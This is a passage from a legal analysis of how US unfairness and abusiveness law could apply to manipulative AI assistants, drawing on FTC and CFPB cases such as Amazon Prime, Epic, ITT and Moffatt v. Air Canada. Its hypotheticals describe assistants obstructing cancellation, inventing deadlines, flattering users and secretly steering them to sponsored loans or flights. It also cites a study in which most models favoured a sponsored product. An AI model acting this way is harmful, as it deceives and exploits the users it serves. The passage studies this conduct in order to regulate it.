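The clearest ruling that an interface was unfair also involved Amazon. Its app store let children buy virtual goods inside games without a password, and parents found the charges later. In 2016 another judge in the same court ruled that this was unfair under the three-part test. Amazon pointed out that it gave refunds, but the judge counted the time parents spent pursuing them as a further injury. He also thought it unreasonable to expect parents to foresee charges in apps labelled as free.

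In 2021 a federal judge in California ruled against MyLife, a website that sells background reports, over its cancellation process. According to Chun's 2024 order, customers could cancel only by telephone, and the person who answered followed a six-part sales script meant to change their minds. The judge held, without a trial, that no reasonable person could call this process "simple". The case is the closest precedent for an assistant that argues with people who want to cancel, because MyLife also used conversation to obstruct cancellation.

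In a newer case, the government alleged that Adobe, the design-software company, steered people into a plan that looked monthly but ran for a year, hid the fee for leaving early behind small icons and links, and made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, an executive compared the fee to heroin for the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead and held that ROSCA covers subscriptions that renew by default. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Adobe had misled anyone.

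### Cases that only settled

The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows its use of unfairness most clearly. According to the FTC, a single button press could charge players while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load or trying to preview an item. Epic received more than a million complaints, and used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. It also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* explains that the complaint treated the billing as an unfair practice, so the FTC did not need to identify a false statement. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and to stop charging people through dark patterns, and the FTC finalized the order in March 2023.

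Vonage, which sells internet telephone service, let people sign up online but made them speak to a "retention" agent by phone to cancel. The FTC alleged that the company made the number hard to find, shortened the line's hours, failed to return calls and kept charging some customers who had cancelled. The agency sued under both the FTC Act and ROSCA, and Vonage settled for $100 million in November 2022.

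Credit Karma, which recommends credit cards and loans, told users that they were "pre-approved" for offers. The FTC alleged that almost a third of applicants for many of these offers were turned down. The company had tested its wording and knew that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a message about excellent odds. This was a straightforward deception case with an unusual injury, since the people turned down had wasted time applying and in some cases damaged their credit scores. The $3 million settlement was meant to compensate them.

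These three settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A chatbot company could still argue in court that a confusing button is not unfair, and Epic's case produced no ruling against that argument. But the settlements show what the FTC looks for, and that it relies most heavily on test results and internal messages showing that a company knew how its design affected users.

### Cancelling by conversation

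Obstruction is the dark pattern that transfers most easily to an assistant. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month for an assistant she no longer uses, and types that she wants to cancel. It asks why. When she says she doesn't need it, it reminds her of the novel they planned together. When she asks again, it offers her a month at half price or a pause. After the sixth reply like this she closes the window, and her card is charged again the next week.

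If the chat is the only way to cancel, the company has roughly the problem that MyLife had. Chun adopted Amazon's own proposed definition of "simple", which was readily understood or performed, and a process that makes even a determined customer give up doesn't meet it. A single discount offer would be easier to defend. Cancelling by chat can be simple. Amazon listed an online chat among its simple ways to cancel Prime, and an assistant that cancelled at Ruth's first request would be simpler than most menus.

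The company will have a better defence if the account settings also have a cancel button. ROSCA does not clearly require every method to be simple, and Amazon argued that one simple method was enough. Chun left that dispute to the jury, but said a jury could find that a method was not simple if a reasonable customer would not have known about it. If Ruth asked the assistant how to cancel and it never mentioned the button, the company could hardly rely on the button.

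A company might also object that the First Amendment protects the assistant's replies as speech. Amazon made a version of this argument, but Chun rejected it because ROSCA regulates how companies sell things online and burdens their speech only incidentally. His reasoning should apply to a conversation about cancelling a subscription, but it would be much less help to an enforcer who objected to what an assistant said about politics or religion.

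### Nagging and false urgency

Nagging means repeating a request that the user has already refused. Dickinson's example is Instagram's prompt to turn on notifications, where the only choices were "OK" and "Not Now". He considers this a borderline case of deception, because a user could come to believe that an optional step was compulsory. An assistant that ends every answer by recommending the paid plan is similar, but it can vary its wording, so users may not recognise the repetition and reviewers searching the logs for a fixed phrase will miss it. Unless the repetition misleads people or wears them down until they pay, the injury is mostly annoyance, which the FTC would probably consider trivial.

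False urgency is easier to challenge. If an assistant falsely tells Ruth that her discount ends tonight, an enforcer can call that statement about price deceptive without using the unfairness test. The survey of shopping websites found 140 with countdown timers that ran out while the offer stayed open. Someone has to add a timer to a web page, but a model may invent a deadline because sales talk in its training data so often contains one. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that messages telling people to act immediately did not raise sales, but their messages were the same for everyone. They did not test deadlines made up to fit a user's own plans, which an assistant could produce.

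### Pressure that appears in only some chats

In the Prime case, the FTC gave the judge screenshots, so he could see the small text and the orange button. But an assistant writes a new reply each time, so Ruth's conversation may be the only one of its kind.

Variation alone does not defeat a claim. Amazon personalised its Prime page using customers' past behaviour, eligibility and shopping cart contents, and Chun could still assess it from examples. But Amazon's designers had written those versions, and the company could list them. No such list exists for a language model's responses, so an enforcer would have to define the practice differently, perhaps as an instruction to retain customers, a training method that rewarded retention, or a measured tendency to obstruct people who ask to cancel. Existing benchmarks that test language models for dark patterns could help measure that tendency.

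The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" harm, so an enforcer can act on an assistant's tendency to cause it. If an assistant obstructs one cancellation in fifty, the rate may look low in a test report, but if a million people ask to cancel, 20,000 of them meet the obstacle. If half of those pay for another month at $20, they lose $200,000 in total.

Evidence of what the company knew will also differ. Amazon's employees discussed unwanted sign-ups in memos, and Epic tested where to put its refund button, but the assistant's company may never have discussed the sentence that kept Ruth from cancelling. An enforcer would look for test results showing that more subscribers stayed with a new version of the model, and for signs that someone asked why. The unfairness test does not require proof of intent, but knowledge matters for penalties under ROSCA and for the personal liability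 of executives.

### Whether users could have avoided the harm

A chatbot company would probably contest avoidability more than any other part of the test. It would say that Ruth was free to ignore the assistant or close the window. The FTC's older cases on sales pressure involved something closer to force. Besides the dismantled furnaces, its 1980 letter cites a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed. In the letter, the FTC also concedes that "undue influence" is hard to define. It limits its authority over such influence to substantial, coercive-like practices that cause significant injury, and a persuasive paragraph on a screen does not obviously qualify.

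The argument is weaker when the assistant controls the task the user is trying to complete. Closing the window does not stop Ruth's payments, and if the assistant has not told her another way to cancel, she cannot easily avoid the next one. The test also depends on whether people had reason to expect the harm. Shoppers know roughly what a pushy web page looks like, but they may be less wary of an assistant that has spent months helping them with their letters and novel, and that can use what it has learned about them to find the argument most likely to work.

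Another precedent may help when earlier chats have shown that a user is vulnerable. The 1980 letter treats the promotion of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients as an unfair use of undue influence. Those sellers were mainly guilty of deception, but the FTC banned the advertisements outright instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because such patients were so susceptible. An enforcer could cite this against an assistant that used an ill user's fear to sell them something. The case would be harder to win if the product was genuine.

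### Lost time and distress

The FTC's general position is that emotional harm "will not ordinarily" make a practice unfair. The 1980 letter allows a possible exception in an extreme case with clear, tangible injury, and gives harassing late-night calls from debt collectors as a comparison. The government went further in its second case against Epic. *Fortnite* connected children and teenagers with strangers through voice and text chat that was on by default, and the FTC called this unfair because some of the young players had been bullied, threatened and sexually harassed. The complaint, filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2022), added that Epic's later controls had not enabled players to avoid these harms. Epic settled, so no judge ruled on whether psychological harm was enough. A case about adults who felt guilty or lonely after talking to a chatbot would be much weaker.

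Lost time has somewhat better support. The judge in the 2016 Amazon case counted the hours parents spent chasing refunds, and Credit Karma paid people for time spent on pointless applications. In both cases, though, the company had drawn people into a transaction that went wrong. Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay. A user who stays another ten minutes has lost time in a different sense, because he may have enjoyed it and could have left. None of these precedents shows how to value that time.

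Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that existing general laws can usually deal with new technology, and that legislators should hesitate before writing special ones. He seems to be right about subscriptions, since ROSCA and the unfairness test cover most of what an assistant might do to keep someone paying. His case is less convincing for distress and wasted time, where general law seldom applied even before chatbots existed. For now, an enforcer would do best to look for a payment. If an assistant makes Ruth feel so guilty about leaving that she keeps her subscription for three more months, the injury is the $60 she paid, and her guilt is evidence of how the company obtained it.

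## Testing whether a company takes abusive advantage

An enforcer who challenges Ruth's last charge as unfair must show that she could not reasonably have avoided it. The test for abusiveness has no such requirement, because it concerns how the company used her situation. The federal ban on abusive practices covers only consumer finance, so the cases so far involve banks, lenders and debt-relief companies.

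The federal definition is in section 5531(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code. An enforcer can apply it as a series of questions:

1. Did the company materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of the product?
2. If not, did the consumer have one of the three listed weaknesses: a lack of understanding, an inability to protect his or her own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company?
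3. Did the company use that weakness for its own benefit?
4. Was the advantage it took unreasonable?

A practice is abusive if the answer to question 1 is yes. Otherwise the enforcer needs a yes to all of questions 2, 3 and 4. Any one of the weaknesses in question 2 is enough for a yes to that question.

### What an enforcer does not have to prove

The CFPB's 2023 policy statement, which the bureau withdrew in 2025, is the fullest guide to these questions. In it, the bureau explained that enforcers don't have to prove substantial injury, because Congress presumed abusive practices to be harmful. The amount of harm still affects the remedy and can help show that an advantage was unreasonable.

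An enforcer can use intent as evidence but does not have to prove it. If a memo shows that a company planned to confuse its customers, the enforcer can infer that it did confuse them. Without such a memo, the enforcer can still rely on the practice's natural consequences or on what customers actually understood.

A company may not take unreasonable advantage of a customer's weakness, even one it did not cause. For example, the customer may have picked up a false belief from a competitor, a friend or his own careless reading. If the company did cause the weakness, that is a further reason to call its advantage unreasonable.

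Besides money, the CFPB counted market share, reputation, cost savings and other operational benefits as advantages, and it thought a scheme could be abusive even if it lost money. A chatbot company that earns nothing from a free user could therefore take advantage of him, for instance by using his misplaced trust to raise the number of active users it reports to investors.

### Interfering with what customers understand

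A company can interfere with a customer's understanding of a term by using fine print or jargon, disclosing the term too late, or adding pop-ups and extra clicks. It can also put something more prominent beside the term, which the CFPB called overshadowing. Some facts matter so much that failing to convey them clearly may be enough to presume interference. The CFPB's examples were the price, limits on using the product, and what happens if the customer defaults.

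All American Check Cashing, a Mississippi company, cashed checks for a fee. According to the CFPB's 2016 complaint, it told employees to keep customers from seeing the fee by counting out the money on top of the receipt or by taking the receipt away quickly. Employees could hide the fee this way without lying about it.

No court decided whether the trick was abusive, because the case settled in November 2022. The owner, Michael Gray, accepted a penalty of $899,350, but the order subtracted the $889,350 he had already paid in state fines, leaving $10,000. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB lawsuit against All American Check Cashing ends in settlement* (2022) notes that the bureau obtained no injunction against him.

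The case against TCF National Bank is closer to interface design. Banks may not charge overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit purchases unless the customer has agreed to overdraft cover. The CFPB alleged in 2017 that TCF had designed its application process to obscure the fees and make the cover seem mandatory for new customers. The bank had a notice explaining the choice but, according to the complaint, asked customers to choose when they were not looking at it.

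In September 2017 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the claims under the overdraft consent rule but let the abusiveness claim go ahead. TCF settled the next year. According to CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Settles with TCF National Bank* (2018), it agreed to an injunction, $25 million in payments to customers, and a $5 million penalty, with the penalty subject to an adjustment for one from another regulator. TCF maintained that its disclosures were lawful. It pointed out, according to American Banker's *CFPB orders TCF to refund consumers for overdraft charges*, that the other regulator had found it complied with the "technical requirements" of the overdraft rule.

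The judge's ruling suggests that a company can satisfy a disclosure rule and still face a claim that it distracted people from the disclosure. But he assumed the CFPB's allegations were true, and the case settled before anyone had to prove them.

### Profiting from a customer's mistake

American Debt Settlement Solutions charged people in debt for negotiating with their creditors. Customers filled in detailed worksheets about their finances before they enrolled. In May 2013, the CFPB alleged that the company knew many of them were very unlikely to complete the program but enrolled them and took their fees anyway. These customers did not understand how long a settlement would take or how much they would pay before they saw any benefit.

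A week later, a Florida court entered a judgment that both sides had agreed to. The judgment described the practice as abusive, but no judge had weighed contested evidence. Covington's *The CFPB's Enforcement of the Prohibition on Abusive Acts and Practices* (2015) stresses that the company had marketed its service as a benefit to people with debt problems, even though the worksheets allegedly showed that it was not. An AI assistant's chat log can serve the same purpose as those worksheets, because users often describe their circumstances and their mistakes in it.

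A company can also profit when complexity leads customers to make mistakes. In a 2022 order against Regions Bank, the CFPB found that the bank processed transactions so counterintuitively that many customers could not tell when they would incur an overdraft fee. The bank charged at least $141 million in these fees.

The CFPB thought that the customer's mistake did not have to be reasonable, as it does in a deception case, and that no minimum number of people had to share it. A customer may also know that something could go wrong without understanding that it probably will. On this reading, a company that notices one user's foolish error and profits from it could be liable even if nobody else would have made it.

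An enforcer can sometimes infer from a purchase that the buyer misunderstood the product. CFPB examiners concluded that some car buyers had not understood a product that covers the gap between a loan and the car's value, because they had paid for it even though their loans were too small for it to benefit them. That inference is reasonable for insurance, since people rarely buy insurance they know they don't need. It would be weaker for a chatbot subscription, since a user may know that he doesn't need the paid plan and want it anyway.

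### Exploiting customers who cannot protect themselves

A customer can fully understand a bad deal and still be unable to refuse it. Prisons used to give people their money in cash or by check, without a fee, when they were released. JPay, a company with exclusive prison contracts, put the money on prepaid cards instead and charged fees for using them. Some of the money was "gate money", which state law provides to help people meet basic needs after prison.

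In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the JPay Enforcement Action*, Chopra said these people could not get their money any other way, choose another card or easily cash out the card without paying. In October 2021, JPay accepted a CFPB consent order that required it to pay $4 million in redress and a $2 million penalty, and to stop charging fees on these cards except after 90 days of inactivity. The findings in a consent order are the agency's own, so JPay's case, like TCF's, produced no final ruling on whether the company's conduct was abusive.

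Few consumers are as captive as JPay's customers. The most detailed judicial discussion of milder cases came in the CFPB's suit against ITT Educational Services, a for-profit college company. According to the complaint, ITT gave students short-term credit for the part of their tuition they could not pay, knowing that most could not repay it. Staff then pressed them to replace it with private loans at interest rates of up to 16.25%. Students who refused had to pay what they owed and the next year's shortfall, or leave partway through their course. ITT expected about 64% of the borrowers to default.

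ITT argued that students were free to leave or find the money elsewhere. In 2015 a federal judge in Indiana, whose opinion appears in Open Casebook's *Student Loans*, called this argument too formal. A consumer can be unable to protect herself "relative to the excessively stronger position of the defendant", even if she could in theory leave. The judge also considered it irrelevant who had made the students vulnerable.

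ITT also objected that it had gained nothing, since it earned no interest or fees on the loans and had guaranteed them. The judge replied that the loans let ITT turn doubtful debts into immediate cash, which was an advantage in the ordinary sense of the word. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and so was interpreting the law's wording without deciding what ITT had done.

The CFPB's much longer 2023 list of such situations included contracts that customers cannot negotiate, relationships that take too much time or effort to leave, and vulnerabilities that affect only particular people. It also covered the time customers spend trying to reach support. In a 2015 complaint, for instance, the bureau alleged that PayPal let customers direct their payments to particular balances only on request, and that many who tried could not reach a representative.

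Almost every consumer contract is non-negotiable, so by this list nearly every customer is unable to protect some interest. The bureau accepted that such relationships are not abusive in themselves. The "unreasonable advantage" test therefore has to separate ordinary business from exploitation.

### Exploiting trust

SettleIT negotiated with creditors for people in debt. In April 2021 the CFPB alleged that the company had promised to work only in its customers' interests but put debts owed to affiliated lenders first. The bureau treated this as taking unreasonable advantage of customers' reasonable reliance. Because the complaint is not a ruling, it shows only how the bureau understood reliance.

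SettleIT's alleged promise was also false, so a deception claim would have covered much of the same conduct. The ban on abusing people's reliance adds most when a company acts as an adviser without making a specific promise. In the CFPB's view, people can reasonably rely on a company that acts as their agent or helps them choose among providers, and such a company may not steer them for its own benefit.

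Two other complaints involved advisers. College Education Services, which sold help with student debt, allegedly had telemarketers pose as counsellors who could design a plan for each borrower. The CFPB accused it of creating "the illusion of expertise and individualized advice". Access Funding bought people's future settlement payments, typically for about 30% of what they were worth at the time. It allegedly told customers they needed independent advice, then sent them to an attorney who did not disclose his ties to the company.

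In the ITT case, staff allegedly told students that they would work in the students' interests, and some students accepted the loans because they believed it. ITT did not train its financial-aid staff to protect students' finances, and judged them mostly by how many students had completed their aid packages. The judge let the reliance claim go ahead, and wrote that whether reliance is reasonable is usually a question of fact for trial. The CFPB did not have to describe how each student relied on the staff.

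ITT also argued that students could not have been coerced into the loans if they trusted ITT enough to want them. The judge rejected this argument because a complaint may offer alternative legal theories about the same facts. An enforcer could likewise claim in the same complaint that a chatbot's user had no practical way to leave or, alternatively, that she stayed because she trusted it.

ITT is the only court decision on reliance that the CFPB cited in its 2023 statement. The bureau's other examples were complaints and its own examiners' findings, so it is unclear how much trust in a seller a court would accept as reasonable. Few people expect a car dealer to put their interests first, and a chatbot company could argue that its users should be just as wary of a product it sells.

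### Two ways to judge whether an advantage is unreasonable

The CFPB has given two quite different accounts of when it would call an advantage unreasonable or a practice abusive. In one, from January 2020, it said it would focus on conduct whose harms to consumers outweighed its benefits. It would generally not allege abusiveness based on the same facts as unfairness or deception. If a company had made a good-faith effort to comply, the bureau would usually seek compensation for customers but not penalties.

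The bureau presented this as a policy on which cases to bring, not as a new definition. But Congress had meant "abusive" to cover more than the unfairness test, which already weighs harm against benefit. The Consumer Federation of America's *Federal Consumer Protection Agency Moves to Weaken Prohibition of "Abusive" Practices* (2020) called the policy an attempt to rewrite federal law.

New leadership withdrew the policy fourteen months later. In its *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices; Rescission* (2021), the CFPB said that weighing harms against benefits had not been helpful in practice, and that Congress could have written a narrower ban if it had wanted one. The bureau also thought the policy had made the law less clear, because terms such as "good-faith effort" left the agency so much discretion.

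The 2023 statement replaced the weighing with the question of whether the company would have gained as much if the customer had understood the product, been able to protect herself, or not trusted the company. If not, the company got a windfall because of her weakness. The CFPB did not require exact figures and would accept a qualitative judgment.

JPay's prepaid cards show how the two approaches differ. A card can be more convenient than a check for someone without a bank account, and the 2020 policy would have counted that convenience in JPay's favour. Under the 2023 approach, the relevant fact was that people had previously received their money for free. JPay could charge them only because they had lost that free option, so the CFPB treated the entire fee as an unreasonable advantage.

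Another sign of unreasonable advantage, according to the bureau, is a business model in which the company profits when its customers fail, as some mortgage lenders did before the 2008 crisis. So is using a customer's weakness to gain leverage over her or deprive her of a legal right. The bureau added that even indifference to bad outcomes that result from a customer's weakness is unreasonable in many circumstances. That would matter to a developer that trains an assistant to increase subscriptions and never checks who is buying them.

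The 2023 approach is closer to the statute, since Congress prohibited taking advantage of consumers without requiring that costs be weighed against benefits. But the windfall question only identifies where a gain came from, not whether it is too large. A gym makes money from members who overestimate how often they will go, and most people would not call that abusive. The CFPB wrote that even a small advantage may be abusive "if it is unreasonable", which is true but doesn't help a company decide which advantages are unreasonable.

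### Whether the standard is too vague

ITT argued that the word "abusive" was too vague to be constitutional. It quoted the CFPB's first director, Richard Cordray, who told Congress in 2012 that it was probably not useful to define such a term in the abstract. The judge agreed that the word was new to this area of law but found that it met the "minimal level of clarity" that the Constitution demands of civil rules for business. Congress had listed the conditions under which conduct counts as abusive, and agencies and courts had already applied the word under debt collection and telemarketing laws.

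A judge in Illinois had reached the same result in 2014, in that state's suit against Alta Colleges. In March 2018, the judge in the All American case also rejected the company's due-process argument, according to Orrick's *District Court approves payday settlement* (2022). In its 2020 statement, the CFPB complained at length about uncertainty but conceded that courts had consistently upheld the definition.

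These rulings make it hard for a company to defeat a claim by calling the standard vague, but they do not show that a company can predict how the standard will apply. Roquemore (2018), in *The CFPB's Ambiguous "Abusive" Standard*, blamed this uncertainty on the bureau's habit of pleading several standards for the same conduct. By January 2020 the bureau had brought 32 cases alleging abusiveness, 30 of which also alleged unfairness or deception. It is hard to tell from such cases what "abusive" covers that "unfair" and "deceptive" do not.

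Covington's *Defining Abusive Acts and Practices* (2017) also found the bureau inconsistent. The bureau called Wells Fargo abusive for opening accounts without customers' permission. But it had not used the word against the Hydra lenders, whose alleged conduct was, if anything, worse. They were accused of making loans to people without their consent and then withdrawing money from their bank accounts.

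The most serious objection is to the word "unreasonable". The CFPB's 2023 statement quotes a 1939 appeals court decision that "unreasonable" is "not a word of fixed content", and that a judge must consider all the relevant circumstances. The bureau took this as permission to be flexible, which might worry a company trying to decide in advance whether its sales practice is legal. In *Stop; Reverse That*, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the position after the 2020 policy was withdrawn as a "Know It When You See It" standard.

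Defenders of the standard reply that courts will work out what it means case by case. At a CFPB symposium in 2019, most of the invited experts wanted the bureau to clarify the term "abusive", and one lawyer said that uncertainty had led clients to curtail some products. Adam Levitin, a law professor, answered that the trade associations had produced no evidence of this. Nicholas Smyth, speaking for Pennsylvania's attorney general, said that every new standard is uncertain for a time and that courts are well equipped to interpret it.

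The history of "unfair" supports them. Courts had been rejecting complaints about the word's vagueness since 1919, and in 1976 an appeals court still described unfair practices as "immoral, unethical, oppressive" or substantially injurious. The clearer test came later. In 2021 the CFPB argued that "abusive" could develop in the same way only if the agency kept using the word in court.

But precedent develops only if judges decide cases, and companies usually settle, as American Debt Settlement Solutions, TCF, JPay and All American all did. Together with the ITT ruling, those settlements give reasonable guidance about hidden fees, customers whom the company expects to fail, captive customers and false promises of loyalty. They give much less guidance about products that are useful to most people but exploit a few of them, and many claims against AI assistants would involve such products.

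### Applying the questions to an AI assistant

Suppose Denise owes $6,000 on credit cards and uses a budgeting app with an AI assistant, which the app advertises as "on your side". She asks the assistant which loan would let her pay off the cards most cheaply. It congratulates her on taking control of her money and recommends a lender that pays the app $150 for each new borrower. It does not mention the payment, or another loan in its database that would have saved her $400 in interest. The federal ban probably covers the app because it gives financial advice.

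**An assistant interferes if it makes it harder for the user to understand a term or condition of the product.** This test would fit well if Denise had asked about the loan's fees and received three paragraphs of encouragement with the fee at the bottom. The encouragement would have overshadowed the fee, much as All American's employees allegedly covered theirs with cash. But in the example, she may understand every term of the loan; she just doesn't know why the assistant chose it.

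Open conversation is even harder to fit under this question. When the assistant flattered the woman about her restaurant plan instead of criticizing it, she misunderstood her prospects, not the terms of her subscription. An enforcer could argue that a tendency to flatter is a "condition" of the product. In the part of the test on lack of understanding, the CFPB read "conditions" to include any express or implicit attribute of a product. But "term or condition" more naturally refers to the deal between the company and the customer, and most conversations with an assistant are about something else.

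The test for **lack of understanding** is whether the company gains because the user is wrong about what the product costs, what it does or what risks it carries. This covers more than interference, because the assistant need not have caused the mistake. Denise does not know about the lender's payment, and the CFPB has treated hidden ties between a company and the businesses it deals with as a condition that customers may misunderstand. The test also fits the pensioner who thought he had to pay to keep his letters. But the mistake has to concern the product. If a user is wrong about his health or his marriage and the assistant agrees with him, an enforcer has to connect that error to a risk of using the assistant.

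**Does the company gain because the user cannot protect themselves, having no practical way to refuse, leave or look elsewhere?** Denise could open another app in a minute, so her position is very different from that of JPay's customers. The question would be more useful if her bank had closed its telephone line and left the assistant as the only way to dispute a charge. It could also apply to someone who has kept years of notes in an assistant and cannot move them elsewhere. The CFPB allowed for vulnerabilities particular to one person, which might include grief or loneliness, but it cited no case to support this.

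The **reliance** test is whether the company has led the user to trust that the assistant is acting for her and uses that trust for its own benefit. This test fits Denise's case best. The app told her it was on her side, took on the job of choosing a loan for her, and used that position to earn a commission. An enforcer would not have to show that the reply contained a false sentence or that she misread a term of the loan.

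The test fits most assistants that act as advisers. People tell them things they would not tell a salesman, and receive answers written for their own situation. They often ask because they lack the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. Some assistants also fill in forms and make purchases, much as ITT's staff allegedly completed almost every step of the students' loan applications. An enforcer could compare the targets used to train an assistant with the way ITT judged its staff. If the developer of Denise's assistant had rewarded it for completed loan applications, that would be good evidence that the assistant was not working for her.

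The main difficulty is the requirement that the user trusted the company to act in her interests, and trusting it to be accurate is not enough. A person can rely on a weather forecast without thinking the forecaster is loyal to her. A slogan that promises a "truth-seeking" assistant therefore gives an enforcer weaker evidence of the required trust than one that promises an assistant on the user's side.

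A company could weaken the claim by disclosing the payment beside the recommendation. Denise would then have less reason to assume that the assistant was choosing only in her interest. A court might still find her trust reasonable if the assistant also assured her that the loan was the best one for her.

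## Judging an assistant that profits from a user's confusion

Confusion is easier to judge than flattery or persuasion, because an enforcer can compare the user's belief with a fact, such as the size of a fee. It is harder to determine what the assistant contributed to the mistake and what the company gained from it.

Suppose Omar asks his bank's assistant about overdraft cover. The bank charges $35 each time it covers a payment, but the assistant tells him that the bank charges only if he stays overdrawn for more than a week. This is an express false claim about cost, so it is deceptive whatever caused the error. It also makes a term of the product harder to understand, which can be abusive even if the bank gains nothing.

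Now suppose Omar already has the mistaken belief when he contacts the assistant. He writes that he likes the cover because the first week is free, and asks whether the cover applies to his debit card. The assistant correctly replies that it does. An enforcer could call this a deceptive omission, since a customer who states a belief about a bank's fee and gets a helpful answer will probably take the belief as confirmed. The bank could respond that Omar's mistake came from somewhere else. The bank has a stronger defense against a claim of abusiveness, at least for now, because it has taken no advantage of Omar if he thinks it over and declines the cover.

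That changes if the assistant answers the same message by recommending the cover and switching it on. The bank then gains a paying customer through a mistake recorded in its own chat log. An assistant that can place orders also skips the page where a customer would normally see the price, so the conversation may be his only chance to learn it. The same reasoning applies if the assistant uses his mistake to steer him to a partner's product for a commission.

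### What the CFPB found at banks

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a CFPB study published in June 2023, found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and that an estimated 37% of the population had dealt with a bank chatbot in 2022. Banks adopted them largely to save money, about $0.70 per conversation by one estimate the CFPB cited.

Many of these chatbots chose their replies from a menu or by keyword. The bureau warned that such a system might not recognise a dispute unless the customer used particular words, and might just repeat the information the customer was disputing. It also described "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit card payment due that day complained of going round in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee as a result. The customer understood the fee,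 so a claim of abusiveness would rest on the customer's inability to avoid it.

The CFPB suspected that some companies preferred automation because software is less likely than a person to waive a fee. It cited a news article about rent-setting software, which is thin evidence about banks. The complaints the bureau received are better evidence, but they show only that these failures happened, not how often. The bureau added in a note that the study imposed no obligations and interpreted no statute.

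The study is also dated. A keyword chatbot could miss Omar's remark about the free week because it couldn't understand what he meant. A current language model usually can, so a bank that uses one has less excuse for leaving the mistake uncorrected.

### The Air Canada refund

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot that created a false belief. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

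Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. It argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people and that the correct information was one click away. The tribunal rejected the first argument. On the second, it saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. It awarded Moffatt the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fares, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

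The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and applied the Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation, so US courts don't have to follow its decision. But Moffatt had to prove more than the FTC would in a deception case, including that the airline was careless and that he suffered a loss. If an American hotel's chatbot misstated the refund policy in the same way, its statement would be presumed material because it concerned cost, and a link to a page with the correct policy would probably not protect the hotel from liability.

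The case would be less straightforward as one of abusiveness. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot to be accurate, but the federal reliance test is whether a consumer relied on the company to act in the consumer's interests. The ground of lack of understanding fits better. Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at such short notice, so the airline made the sale because of the mistake. The gain was accidental when the chatbot gave its answer, but it looked more like taking advantage once the airline had seen the screenshot and still kept the money.

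### Whether a hallucination can be abusive

It is unclear whether Moffatt's chatbot used a language model, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. But language models do hallucinate, and Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic UDAP*, a paper mainly about discrimination in lending, that existing consumer law may cover such errors.

Gillis and colleagues begin with deception. People ask chatbots for advice on money and health, the answers are often wrong, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead a reasonable person about something important. Companies usually respond with a warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Gillis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, particularly if the company offers the chatbot as a source of advice. They cite a case against FleetCor, a seller of fuel cards, in which the court held that "tiny,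 inscrutable print" did not correct the impression its advertisements gave about savings.

The comparison with FleetCor is limited because a short, readable warning under every answer is not tiny print. The warning's weakness is that it doesn't tell users which answers are wrong. How much that matters depends on who has the right answer. If someone asks a general-purpose assistant about a medieval battle, it is reasonable to suggest checking elsewhere. But if a bank tells customers to check what its own assistant says about its fees, it is asking them to do something the Canadian tribunal thought they should not have to do.

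Gillis and colleagues argue that hallucinations can also be abusive. Their examples are a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms and a tax-preparation chatbot that makes up deductions. They write that both could "exploit consumer reliance" as well as mislead.

The mortgage example is persuasive, but interference is a better ground for it than reliance. A false statement about repayment interferes with the borrower's understanding of a term, which is enough by itself to make the practice abusive. If the borrower pays too little because of the statement and the company charges a late fee, the company has also profited from the misunderstanding.

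The tax example is harder because the deductions are not terms of the product. A customer who claims them may later owe tax and penalties to the government, but the company earns its usual fee whether the advice is right or wrong. An enforcer would need to show something more, for instance that the invented deductions attracted customers by promising them larger refunds. Otherwise, deception is the better claim.

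A hallucination can favour either the company or the user. If a bank's assistant understates a fee as often as it overstates it, and the bank honours the lower figure, the errors are a nuisance but give the bank little advantage. If the bank corrects only the errors that cost it money and keeps what it gains from the rest, an enforcer has a reasonable case that it is exploiting its customers. The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering excludes ordinary hallucinations, but correcting them selectively would be the company's choice.

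### Paid content inside the conversation

A user can also be confused about why the assistant recommended something. In *The Luring Test* (2023), the FTC attorney Michael Atleson warned that people could easily come to think a chatbot "understands them and is on their side". He wrote that AI output should clearly separate paid content from the rest, and that people should know if an AI is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

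The FTC later deleted AI-related posts from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. New York University's law school hosts a copy of Atleson's post, which dates from that period. The deletions did not change the law on disguised advertising, and steering users for money without disclosing it would also fit the FTC's 2026 proposal.

Operators can easily steer language models in this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which an operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 models tested recommended it. The newer study found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Users have no reason to take this precaution if nobody has told them about the sponsorship, but a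 company might still cite the finding to argue that they could have avoided the harm.

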